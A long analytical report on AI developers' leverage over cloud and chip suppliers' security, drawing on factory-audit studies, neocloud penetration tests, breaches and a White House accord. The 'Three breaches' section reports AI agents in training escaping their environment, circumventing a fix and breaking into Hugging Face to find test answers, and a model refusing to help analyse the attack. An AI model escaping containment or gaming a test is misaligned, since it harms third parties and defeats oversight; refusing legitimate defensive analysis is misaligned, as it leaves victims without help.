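This is only indirect evidence about buyer share, because the researchers measured how much HP spent at a supplier, not what fraction of the supplier's sales came from HP. A giant contract manufacturer could be among HP's largest suppliers and still earn most of its money from other customers, while a small factory outside the top 100 could depend on HP almost entirely. Distelhorst and colleagues expected the top suppliers to comply less, reasoning that a supplier with a secure place can safely refuse. Anyone who judges leverage by buyer share would expect them to comply more. The same supplier could have more to lose and also know that HP needs it, and the two effects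 would then cancel out.

Factories making specialized goods complied about as well as makers of commodities, which does not fit well with the theory that suppliers are harder to influence when they are harder to replace. Distelhorst and colleagues point out that electronics manufacturing is modular and that companies in it make few investments that suit only one partner, so even a specialized supplier may have had little leverage over HP. AI developers, by contrast, spend heavily on adapting their software to one supplier's chips.

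Location mattered far more than the factory's own characteristics. The researchers attribute this to regulators, who can fine a factory for what the buyer's auditors find, and to independent groups that can press for changes. In Guadalajara, Mexico, HP's auditors found that suppliers were mistreating agency workers, for example by requiring pregnancy tests before hiring. The employers and a local labor group, CEREAL, set up a dispute process that handled over 4,000 complaints and settled cases in one to three months, compared with one to three years in court. By 2009, no HP supplier in Mexico was violating the code's rules on agency workers. In China, managers told the researchers that local officials had promised not to enforce the overtime limit until hours reached nearly three times the legal maximum.

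Wealthier countries tend to have stronger institutions, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the gap between China and the other developing countries in the sample was large, even though their regulators were of similar quality.

HP's suppliers improved on 12 of 20 items between their first and last audits. The share of factories complying with limits on hazardous content in products rose from 50% to 84%. Compliance on working hours rose only from 22% to 30%, which could be chance, and compliance on wages stayed at 57%. The wage figure may hide some progress, because auditors had begun to catch unpaid training that they had earlier missed. But complying on hours and wages also costs a factory money every week, so this pattern would be expected if suppliers grant cheap requests and resist expensive ones. HP had no comparison group of unaudited factories,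 so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement it caused.

### What changed when Gap threatened to stop buying

Amengual and Distelhorst studied 1,366 factories in 33 countries that supply the clothing retailer Gap, using audits from 2010 to 2019. They estimate that Gap often buys more than a third of a supplier's output, which makes its suppliers a fair match for a neocloud with one dominant customer.

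Gap's system defines more than 700 kinds of violation. A computer turns those found at a factory into a score, and the factory passes if the score reaches a fixed mark. Until mid-2016, a factory that failed got a plan for correcting its violations and extra help from Gap's compliance staff, but Gap rarely stopped buying from a factory because of an audit. New managers then had the people who place Gap's orders warn failing factories that they might lose its business, and senior buyers attended the meetings. Gap usually gave a factory a second chance, but it dropped markedly more of those that failed twice in a row.

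Amengual and Distelhorst isolated the effect of a failing grade by comparing factories that barely failed with factories that barely passed, a method called regression discontinuity. Managers can't control a score to the exact point, since a worker who leaves boxes in front of an emergency exit on the day of the audit can make the factory fail. Whether a factory near the passing mark passes is therefore close to chance. If the factories that barely failed do better at the next audit than those that barely passed, the likely cause is the failing grade and Gap's response to it.

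| Suppliers and period | Effect of failing on the next score | Plausible range (95%) | Audits compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2010–2014, no threat | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 | 1,164 |
| All, 2015 to mid-2016, no threat | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 | 172 |
| All, mid-2016 to 2019, with threat | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 | 275 |
| Under 4.5 years with Gap, 2010–2014, no threat | −0.4 points | −4.2 to 3.5 | 621 |
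| Over 4.5 years, 2010–2014, no threat | −1.6 points | −5.0 to 1.8 | 654 |
| Under 6 years, with threat | +3.8 points | −10.8 to 18.4 | 84 |
| 6 years or more, with threat | +25.9 points | 9.6 to 42.3 | 73 |

With the threat in place, a failing grade made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. A failing grade had no detectable effect without the threat, and the estimate for 2010–2014 is precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain.

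Gap's own staff did most of these audits and might have gone easier on factories that had been warned. But auditors from Better Work, a program of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, found the same pattern, with no effect before the threat and a gain of 29 points after it. That figure is based on only 38 audits and has a range of 5.5 to 53 points. Gap also began returning sooner to factories that had failed. When the researchers excluded these early visits, the gain was 10 to 13 points, with somewhat weaker statistical support.

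The comparison between the two periods is less reliable than the comparison within each. Gap had new managers and was concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers, and something else may have changed in 2016 that the researchers did not notice. The method also does not measure how factories far below the mark responded. They might have tried harder than those near it, or given up.

Gap's suppliers already depended on it before 2016, yet Amengual and Distelhorst found that a failing grade in that period had no effect even on the factories from which Gap bought the most. Gap's new policy mainly made suppliers think they were more likely to lose its business if they ignored its code. A neocloud's largest customer may likewise gain no influence from its share of the neocloud's sales until the neocloud believes the customer would leave over noncompliance.

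Buyer share probably still matters once a buyer has made a threat. The researchers suspect that suppliers would care less about losing a smaller customer. A factory might have ignored the same threat from a customer that bought 5% of its output. However, the researchers do not report whether factories that sold Gap a larger share of their output improved more under the threat.

### Old and new suppliers

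In Gap's supply chain, relationship length also predicted compliance only after the threat. Many scholars expect cooperation to work better between long-term partners, who trust each other and share information. But before the threat, Gap's long-standing suppliers responded to a failing grade no more than its newer ones. After it, suppliers that had worked with Gap for at least six years improved by about 26 points, and the others by about 4.

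That difference is uncertain because each estimate rests on fewer than 100 audits. The plausible range for newer suppliers includes the 11.6-point average, so they may have responded too. If the difference is real, the simplest explanation is that older suppliers had more to lose. Amengual and Distelhorst cite evidence that business relationships become more valuable to suppliers over time and that long-standing buyers pay better margins. An older supplier may also have fitted its planning to Gap's, which would make switching buyers costly. Relationship length may also partly reflect sales volume, since a factory that has supplied Gap for ten years may sell more to it than a newer supplier does.

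A long relationship can also make it harder for the buyer to reward or punish suppliers. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) studied a North American sportswear company that they call Active, which had about 70 factories and a good reputation on labor standards. They matched 1,940 violations with 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to 2015.

Active's compliance staff persuaded many factories to improve, and Active stopped buying from some of the bad ones. Otherwise, it made very little use of its orders to encourage compliance. Factories that improved their standards did not get more business, and if anything, orders grew at factories whose standards got worse. One clothing factory had 13 violations in spring 2012, nearly twice the average, and $2.1 million in orders. By mid-2014 it had corrected everything the previous audit had found, but its orders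 were about the same.

Amengual and colleagues found no sign that less compliant factories were cheaper. Active wanted stable relationships, which made orders hard to move. It did not make future orders depend on performance, a step the OECD recommends to AI companies. The researchers acknowledge contrary evidence that exporters in 36 countries received more orders, on average, after they improved. Active's factories did correct about two-thirds of the violations, so persuasion may sometimes be enough, but there was no comparison group to show how many they would have corrected anyway.

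### Good audit records that need no leverage

A brand's oldest suppliers may have the best audit scores only because the brand dropped its worst suppliers. In an invented example, a brand starts with 100 factories. Half comply with 80% of its code and half with 40%, so the average is 60%. No factory's compliance changes, but each year the brand drops a fifth of the remaining poor performers. After six years it has the 50 good factories and about 13 of the poor ones, averaging 72%. A researcher who compared them with newly hired factories averaging 60% would attribute the 12-point difference to the length of the relationship, although it came entirely from dropping suppliers.

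Gap's figures pass this test because, under the threat, factories that barely failed an audit were no more likely to disappear before the next one than factories that barely passed. The gain therefore came from factories that stayed.

Buyers also select suppliers before the relationship begins. Gap probably screened out many factories with poor conditions at the first audit, and these don't appear in the data. Compliance can also cause a long relationship. Oka (2012), whom Amengual and colleagues cite, found that Cambodian factories with good health and safety records won long-term orders from buyers that cared about their reputations.

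A developer that only wants its weights to be safe can be content with a cloud company's good record, because choosing a careful company protects the weights as well as reforming a careless one would. Mistaking that record for proof of influence becomes a problem when the developer relies on that influence to get something new.

A buyer can also mistake luck for the effect of its own efforts. Between 2015 and mid-2016, before Gap made any threats, 64% of the factories that failed an audit passed the next one, compared with 85% under the threat. In the earlier period, the comparison with factories that barely passed gave no sign that failing had caused the improvement, though the estimate has a wide range. Many factories fail on an unusually bad day, and the next audit usually falls on a more ordinary one. Similarly, a developer that complains to its cloud company after the slowest month of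 patching on record will probably see faster patching the next month, even if the company ignores the complaint.

How often a buyer audits its suppliers can distort the comparison in the other direction. In HP's data, each additional audit was associated with a labor score about 5 points lower, probably because HP sent auditors more often to factories it considered risky. A brand that monitors its largest suppliers most closely may similarly record more violations there, which would make buyer share seem to reduce compliance.

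Auditors also affect what a buyer learns. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to their later summary of the work. Audit teams reported fewer violations if the team had visited the supplier before, if its members had less experience or training, if all of them were men, or if the supplier paid for the audit.

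The first of these findings matters for relationship length, because if a brand keeps sending the same team to its oldest suppliers, their records may improve over the years even if the factories don't. The finding on payment should worry AI developers, because cloud companies typically commission their own security audits and give customers a summary. HP's data are more reassuring about in-house auditors. At 29 factories audited by both HP's staff and outside firms, HP's staff found compliance with 56% of the labor items, while the outside firms found 51%. HP's staff were stricter on health and safety, where they found 44% compliance and the outside firms found 55%. These differences could all be due to chance.

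Suppliers can also appear to comply without changing much. In 2007, HP's auditors found 8 major and 33 minor violations at a factory in Shenzhen and noted that it had no union. The factory set up a branch of the official union and put one of its own personnel managers in charge. A year later, only 3 of 16 workers interviewed knew the branch existed, and the factory was underpaying overtime. An auditor who checked only for a union would have recorded an improvement. Similarly, a data center might have an incident-response plan that none of its night staff have read.

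### What carries over to AI suppliers

All of this evidence concerns labor and environmental standards, and the differences between clothing factories and cloud companies mostly make Gap's success harder to repeat. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), the published version of the Gap study, adds that the threat worked best on suppliers facing strong competition from makers of similar products. Clothing factories have thin margins and many rivals, while chip companies and hyperscalers have few rivals and, for now, other buyers waiting. Gap's result is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia or Amazon would give in to a threat, even from a customer they would not want to lose.

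A neocloud that has one dominant customer and has to compete for its next contract is the closest match. Even there, the developer can only threaten to withdraw business that it is free to move. Active placed about 900 purchase orders a season and could have used each one to favor a better factory, but it seldom did. If a company that places new orders every season finds it hard to move them, a developer with take-or-pay contracts and software adapted to particular chips will find it even harder.

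These studies don't cover suppliers that compete with their customers. None of them describes HP's contract manufacturers or Gap's factories as rivals of the brands they served. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, so they might gain something from losing it as a customer. That would weaken Anthropic's threat to leave, but nobody can estimate by how much from factory audits.

AI developers have one advantage over clothing brands. A factory gains little from paying overtime correctly, apart from keeping customers like Gap. A cloud company has its own reasons to patch quickly and keep intruders out, because a break-in could drive away many customers at once. It may therefore meet basic security requirements without pressure, in which case a developer needs leverage mainly for expensive or unusual ones, such as separate guarded rooms. A high rate of compliance by AI suppliers would then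 be even weaker evidence of the buyer's influence than it is in clothing.

Gap's method also depends on auditors being able to see failures and suppliers being able to correct them before the next visit. Its informal rule allowed a factory to fail once, which is tolerable for problems such as missing protective equipment. Highest-severity violations at failing factories fell from an average of 0.8 to 0.2 by the next audit. With model weights, however, the first failure may be a theft that nobody can undo. Auditors are also poor at detecting some violations, such as interference with workers who want to form a union, and theft by a technician with valid access is probably at least as hard to detect. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing patching deadlines and visitor records than to preventing theft.

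Two features of Gap's program seem easy to copy. First, the warning came from the people who placed the orders. A cloud company gets a mixed message if a customer's security team complains while its colleagues negotiate a larger contract. Second, Gap set the pass mark and the consequence of failing in advance, so suppliers did not have to guess which violations it would overlook.

HP's results suggest that a developer should also look at the law where its supplier operates. Regulators who inspect and fine can give suppliers more reason to act on a customer's findings, and some banks believed that foreign rules had helped them get audit rights from cloud companies. The comparison between HP's suppliers and AI suppliers is loose, because labor inspectors enforce rules that exist in nearly every country, while few laws specify how a data center must protect a customer's model. A supplier therefore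 risks less by ignoring a developer's complaint about a camera than HP's Czech suppliers did by ignoring a complaint about agency workers, because the state was also starting to police agency work.

No developer will be able to repeat the Gap study on its own suppliers, since the main estimate used 275 audits near the pass mark and a large developer rents from perhaps five or ten companies. An experiment would need fewer observations. In Bangladesh, 29 multinational clothing companies enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees on suppliers chosen at random from 84 factories, and compliance with the law and measures of safety improved. The experiment did not vary buyer share, but its design would suit AI. Several developers could agree on one request, such as fixing serious flaws within 14 days, randomly choose which data centers get it in January and which in July, and compare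 the two groups' repair times before July.

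## What security tests and incidents show about AI suppliers

AI suppliers have no public audit records like those for HP's or Gap's factories. The closest substitute comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies that rent out AI chips. Between April and July 2026, its staff tested 32 clusters, or groups of connected machines, at 25 cloud companies. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that some customers could see far more of one another's business than they should.

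### What the testers found

The testers worked from inside the machines, as a customer would. They checked whether the software was recent enough to be free of known serious flaws and whether the barriers between customers held. They looked only for publicly known flaws and setup mistakes. Some of the flaws had been public for more than three years.

Nanos and colleagues describe cases from the 25 providers, mostly without naming them, and don't count how many failed each check. The main cases were as follows.

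| What the testers could do | Who was exposed | How the provider responded |
|---|---|---|
| Read usage records of every other customer of one provider | Banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency | Fixed it within a week, and the testers confirmed the repair |
| Run their own code in another customer's account, which they showed on a second account of their own | Other customers on the same machines, including a company that runs AI models for the public | Fixed it after repeated reminders over a few months |
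| List 532 names of machines and connections on one provider's internal network | Other customers, whose names appeared in the list | The testers told it what to change, but give no repair time |
| Find 80 machines on another provider's network, though the provider had given them only four | Whoever else used that network | Blamed the rush to deliver the machines, and corrected the network before further tests |
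| Break out of one layer of separation at several providers | Nobody, as far as the testers went, because a second layer remained | The testers give no repair times |

SemiAnalysis gave providers 90 days to fix the flaws it found, and no deadline expired. This offers limited reassurance, because the article came out on August 30, before the deadline for any flaw reported after June 1. In some cases the testers also relied on the provider's written confirmation of a repair and did not check it themselves.

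Only a few of the neoclouds had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. The others mostly patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. A developer whose contract requires serious flaws to be fixed within 14 days would therefore be asking many of these companies to change how they work.

SemiAnalysis had a buyer share of practically zero when it obtained these repairs, since it tests clusters that the providers give it. When a provider was slow or confrontational, SemiAnalysis told the provider's customers, prospective customers and investors about the flaws. This is good evidence that a company can influence a cloud provider without buying much from it. But most of the repairs were cheap, often a matter of installing current software or correcting a setting, and a provider might still refuse to rebuild its network or hire guards.

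Pressure on a company's reputation can also lead it to try to change what is published about it. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published finding about what customers could see, because it might damage the brand. The team said engineers had already fixed the problem. SemiAnalysis kept the finding.

### Whether large AI customers get better security

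The results are anonymous, so readers can't match each provider's failures with its customers to see whether providers with large AI customers did better. Even if the results named each provider and its customers, the sample would be too small to detect anything but a large difference. If about half of the 25 providers had a large AI customer, the two groups' pass rates would have to differ by roughly 40 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

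SemiAnalysis does name providers in its general ratings. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and gave only 19 a medal, from Platinum down to Bronze. The table shows seven providers with close ties to large AI companies.

| Provider | A large AI company it serves | Rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Platinum |
| Nebius | Microsoft | Platinum |
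| Google Cloud | Anthropic | Gold |
| Oracle | OpenAI | Gold |
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI | Silver |
| Lambda | Anthropic | Silver |
| Crusoe | OpenAI, through Oracle | Bronze |

All seven earned a medal, while most of the 77 did not. This is equally consistent with large customers improving their suppliers and with large customers choosing good ones, a selection effect that also complicates factory audits. CoreWeave says it serves nine of the ten leading model makers and has held the top rating in all three editions. It already had that rating in early 2025, before some of its biggest contracts. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its large commitment to Lambda only in 2026, which is too recent for Lambda's case to be useful evidence.

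The ratings are also a poor measure of security. SemiAnalysis has based them on ten criteria, including price and availability, and compares providers with one another rather than with a fixed standard. A provider could earn a medal for fast, reliable machines despite mediocre security. Azure, for example, passed all four software checks in one comparison, but the testers found an Nvidia driver older than the safe minimum in another of its environments.

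SemiAnalysis tests and rates managed clusters, where the provider runs much of the software, but the largest developers mostly don't buy these. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare machines, assume that no part of the network is safe, and generally let the provider's staff view the labs' systems but not change them. OpenAI's machines at CoreWeave may therefore be much safer than a start-up's, or they may have weaknesses that no tester has looked for.

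Databricks, a data company and a smaller buyer, had a less encouraging experience. Its co-founder Patrick Wendell said in November 2026 that only one neocloud separated customers well enough for Databricks to consider it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. He wrote that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to keep customers apart or guard a data center. Databricks chose Nebius for some of its research. Rejecting the others protected its data, but gave them a reason to improve only if they knew why they had lost the business.

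### Three breaches

Tests reveal a supplier's weaknesses, while a real breach also shows how the supplier responds. In November 2025, an attacker stole OpenAI's customer data from the analytics company Mixpanel. According to OpenAI's public notice, Mixpanel became aware of the attack on November 9, told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI did not say when Mixpanel first warned it. OpenAI's standard terms give suppliers 48 hours to send such a warning, but outsiders don't know whether Mixpanel had signed those terms or met the deadline.

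OpenAI needed 16 days to learn exactly whose data had been taken, and it could not get the data back. After the breach, it dropped Mixpanel and pressed its other suppliers by announcing stricter security requirements for all of them.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that data-labeling contractors had misused a key to its models. Its requirements for the contractors' employers are not public. A duty to report breaches would have helped only if those employers had noticed the misuse. Anthropic cut off the access itself, so the case provides little evidence about whether it could have made the employers act.

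The third breach ran in the opposite direction. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that most developers use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training escaped its research environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. Nanos and colleagues give this timeline:

- July 4: OpenAI discovers that its agents have been misusing an internal server and repairs it.
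- July 8: The agents get around the repair.
- July 9 to 11: They enter Hugging Face's systems and gain control of several clusters.
- July 13: Hugging Face detects and contains the attack, and soon publishes an account without knowing who was behind it.
- July 19: OpenAI finds stolen credentials while investigating its own systems, and warns Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible.

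Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until days later. No contract between the two companies on reporting such incidents is public. The usual clause requires the supplier to report incidents to the developer, so it would not have covered a break-in by the developer's own models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in August Meta became the third large lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during testing. Suppliers therefore have good reason to put security requirements on developers too.

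Hugging Face also had limited influence over model makers. Claude refused to help analyze the attack because the questions looked like requests for hacking help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A customer has no time to negotiate an exemption from a model's safeguards during a break-in, so it has to arrange one beforehand.

None of these breaches is known to have exposed a developer's secret model weights. This is weak evidence that suppliers keep weights safe, because suppliers and developers can agree to keep incidents secret and may not notice a theft.

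### Measuring influence directly

A developer could use records that outsiders lack to measure its influence over a supplier without relying on buyer share. Four measures cover most of what the developer needs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to record beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements accepted | Requirements the supplier accepted ÷ requirements the developer requested, leaving out what every customer gets | What the developer gave in return |
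| Audits allowed | Audits that took place ÷ audits requested | How much the auditors could see, and how much warning the supplier had |
| Median time to repair | The middle value of the days from report to confirmed repair | How serious each flaw was, and who decided that |
| Exceptions granted | Times the developer excused the supplier from a requirement ÷ times the requirement applied | The reason, and when the exception ends |

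The first measure leaves out standard terms because the supplier changes nothing to offer them. If a cloud company already encrypts every customer's stored files, its promise to encrypt the developer's files is not a sign of the developer's influence.

Measures of repair time also need to include unfinished repairs. Otherwise, a supplier that never repairs its worst flaws will look fast. Suppose a supplier has repaired three flaws, in 5, 8 and 12 days, and two more are still open after 60 days. The median is 8 days for the finished repairs but 12 days for all five flaws, because the two open ones have already taken longer than that.

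A supplier may start repairing flaws faster for its own reasons, so comparing repair times before and after a developer's request is not enough to show that the request had an effect. The developer should also compare repair times for the flaws it asked about with those for flaws it didn't ask about.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A developer rents separate machines from North, a neocloud, and South, a hyperscaler. It asks both to fix serious flaws within 14 days, and both agree in writing. It makes no request about less serious flaws. Six months later, its records look like this:

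| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the supplier's revenue | 45% | 3% |
| Requirements accepted | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Audits allowed | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Median repair time for serious flaws, before and after | 50 days, then 44 | 20 days, then 9 |
| Median repair time for lesser flaws, before and after | 70 days, then 65 | 40 days, then 38 |
| Exceptions granted for serious flaws | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

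Buyer share suggests that the developer has far more influence over North, and so do the signed terms and the audits. The repair record points the other way. Lesser flaws show roughly how much each supplier would have sped up without a request, so the developer can subtract that change from the change in serious flaws:

North: (44 − 50) − (65 − 70) = −1 day

South: (9 − 20) − (38 − 40) = −9 days.

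The request seems to have saved about nine days at South and almost none at North. One plausible reason is that North wants to comply but can't. IT-Online reports that many neoclouds spend much more cash than they generate and rely on borrowing, so North may have signed to win the order without hiring the engineers to do the work. South may have had the engineers and only needed a reason to change their priorities.

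Leaving excused flaws out of the record would make North look better than it is. Five of its 12 serious flaws took 6, 9, 11, 13 and 14 days to fix, and the other seven took longer. If the developer excludes those seven, North's median falls from 44 days to 11, and it appears to meet the deadline every time. The developer may have granted the exceptions because it couldn't spare North's machines, in which case they are a sign of North's leverage over the developer.

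The developer can get South to patch faster, but South let the developer's auditors in only once, so the developer knows little about South's doors and technicians. A single score that averaged repairs and audits would hide this difference. The remedies also differ by supplier. At North, the developer could install patches with its own staff or pay for more engineers, and at South it could look for an outside auditor that South will accept.

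### Where direct measures mislead

A developer usually has too few suppliers to learn whether buyer share predicts compliance in general. With five suppliers, for example, there are only ten pairs to compare. Even if buyer share had no relation to how fast suppliers repair flaws, the supplier with the larger buyer share would be faster in at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time. Developers could learn more by giving their records to a trusted body that combined them without revealing names, though they would have to comply with competition law.

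Individual flaws are more numerous, but they aren't independent. One delayed software update can leave 12 flaws open at once, in which case a developer that counts 12 failures has seen only one. How long a cloud company takes to repair a flaw also depends on when the maker of the affected chip or software publishes a fix, which the cloud company doesn't control.

The share of requirements accepted has another weakness, because negotiators don't ask for what they expect to be refused. If a developer's security team wanted 15 measures, its negotiators dropped six before the first meeting, and the supplier accepted the other nine, the share accepted would be 100%, even though the developer got only 60% of what its security team wanted. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, similarly argues that researchers of local politics who study only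 open decisions miss the power to keep an issue from coming up.

A developer can reduce this error by having its security team list everything it wants before negotiations begin, then record why any items are dropped. The record will still miss influence that occurs without a request, such as when a supplier improves its security before anyone asks because it expects a demanding customer.

Suppliers can also limit their improvements to what a customer counts. If a developer tracks serious flaws, the supplier can classify a flaw as less serious, or move engineers from lesser flaws to serious ones. Moving engineers would also distort the North and South calculation, because slower repairs of lesser flaws would make the request seem more effective than it was. SemiAnalysis publishes its list of minimum software versions and the program that checks them. This helps careful providers, but others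 could update the listed software without fixing a badly designed network. Nanos and colleagues consider such designs the more serious problem, because a single mistake can then expose every customer.

A developer can make this harder by making some checks without warning and varying those checks from year to year. It should also test machines in ordinary use, because a cluster that the supplier has prepared for an inspection may have unusually few problems, or may be unfinished, as with the provider that blamed the rush.

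### Standards that cover every customer

A small developer may never have enough influence to get good security from a large supplier by itself, but it can benefit from the security the supplier provides to all its customers. Two common standards are SOC 2, under which an independent auditor reports on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, which certifies how the company manages security risks. Both are useful as a minimum, but the weakest providers in SemiAnalysis's first ratings, in 2025, lacked even these, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

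Neither standard sets a 14-day limit for repairs or specifies how to stop a technician from copying model weights, but a standard written for AI could do both. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs to the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. If several developers asked for the same level, a supplier could build to it once instead of negotiating each measure with each customer. This would give the supplier a reason to agree regardless of the size of any one order.

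Some of the companies that would have to meet such standards are writing their own. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed a security alliance whose members define its standards, according to a blog post by the consultant Alex Goryachev. Members know what is practical, but they also have an incentive to choose rules they already meet.

A supplier may also offer better protection to all its customers in order to compete. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced controls under which customers hold the keys to their stored data and approve each visit by CoreWeave's staff to their machines. Chen Goldberg, an executive vice president, said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". Some of the controls are still planned, including wider protection of data while the chips are using it. Customers also still have to trust CoreWeave's promise not to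 train models on their data. But they don't need leverage over CoreWeave to keep control of their keys.

Helping a supplier can work when pressuring it doesn't, especially with a supplier like North. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned in September 2026 that rogue AI agents might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged companies whose models are good at cybersecurity to help neoclouds improve their defenses, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*. A developer that found and explained a supplier's flaws would be doing roughly what SemiAnalysis did.

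Outside audits would let customers trust a standard without inspecting every building themselves. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes permanent third-party oversight of American AI systems operating abroad. The paper discloses that its authors have an interest in the idea, and it leaves open who would accredit the overseers, control their conflicts of interest and bear liability for their mistakes. These questions matter because factory auditors report fewer violations when the supplier pays them.

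### What the White House accord's audits cover

The best-known promise of outside audits in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the work.

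Three of the signatories, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, are important suppliers to other developers. SpaceX's AI unit had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*.

The audits do not expressly cover what these three companies supply to other developers. Each company promises to control the capabilities and alignment of "its models" and to keep those models from hacking other systems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work, which for SpaceX means the controls on Grok. The promise does not cover whether a SpaceX technician could copy Claude's weights or how quickly Nvidia repairs its chip software.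 None of the four layers mentions protecting a company's own weights from theft.

The audits might still help other developers indirectly. An auditor who checks how Google monitors its Gemini models may examine data centers and access records that also matter to Anthropic. Anthropic's auditor might ask how Anthropic's controls work on Amazon's machines. But Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have not signed the accord, so an auditor would need their permission to inspect their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have to obtain that access through their own contracts.

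The signatories are still working out details that will determine how much the audits achieve, even for their own models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop standards together. They agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

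Anthropic and OpenAI will discuss those standards with three of their suppliers. They could propose that the audits also cover computing and chips sold to other developers, starting with who can access a customer's model weights and how fast the supplier repairs serious flaws. Google and SpaceX might object to showing an auditor more of their business than the accord requires. But both would also benefit, since they store their own models in data centers and run them on chips whose software they need to trust.
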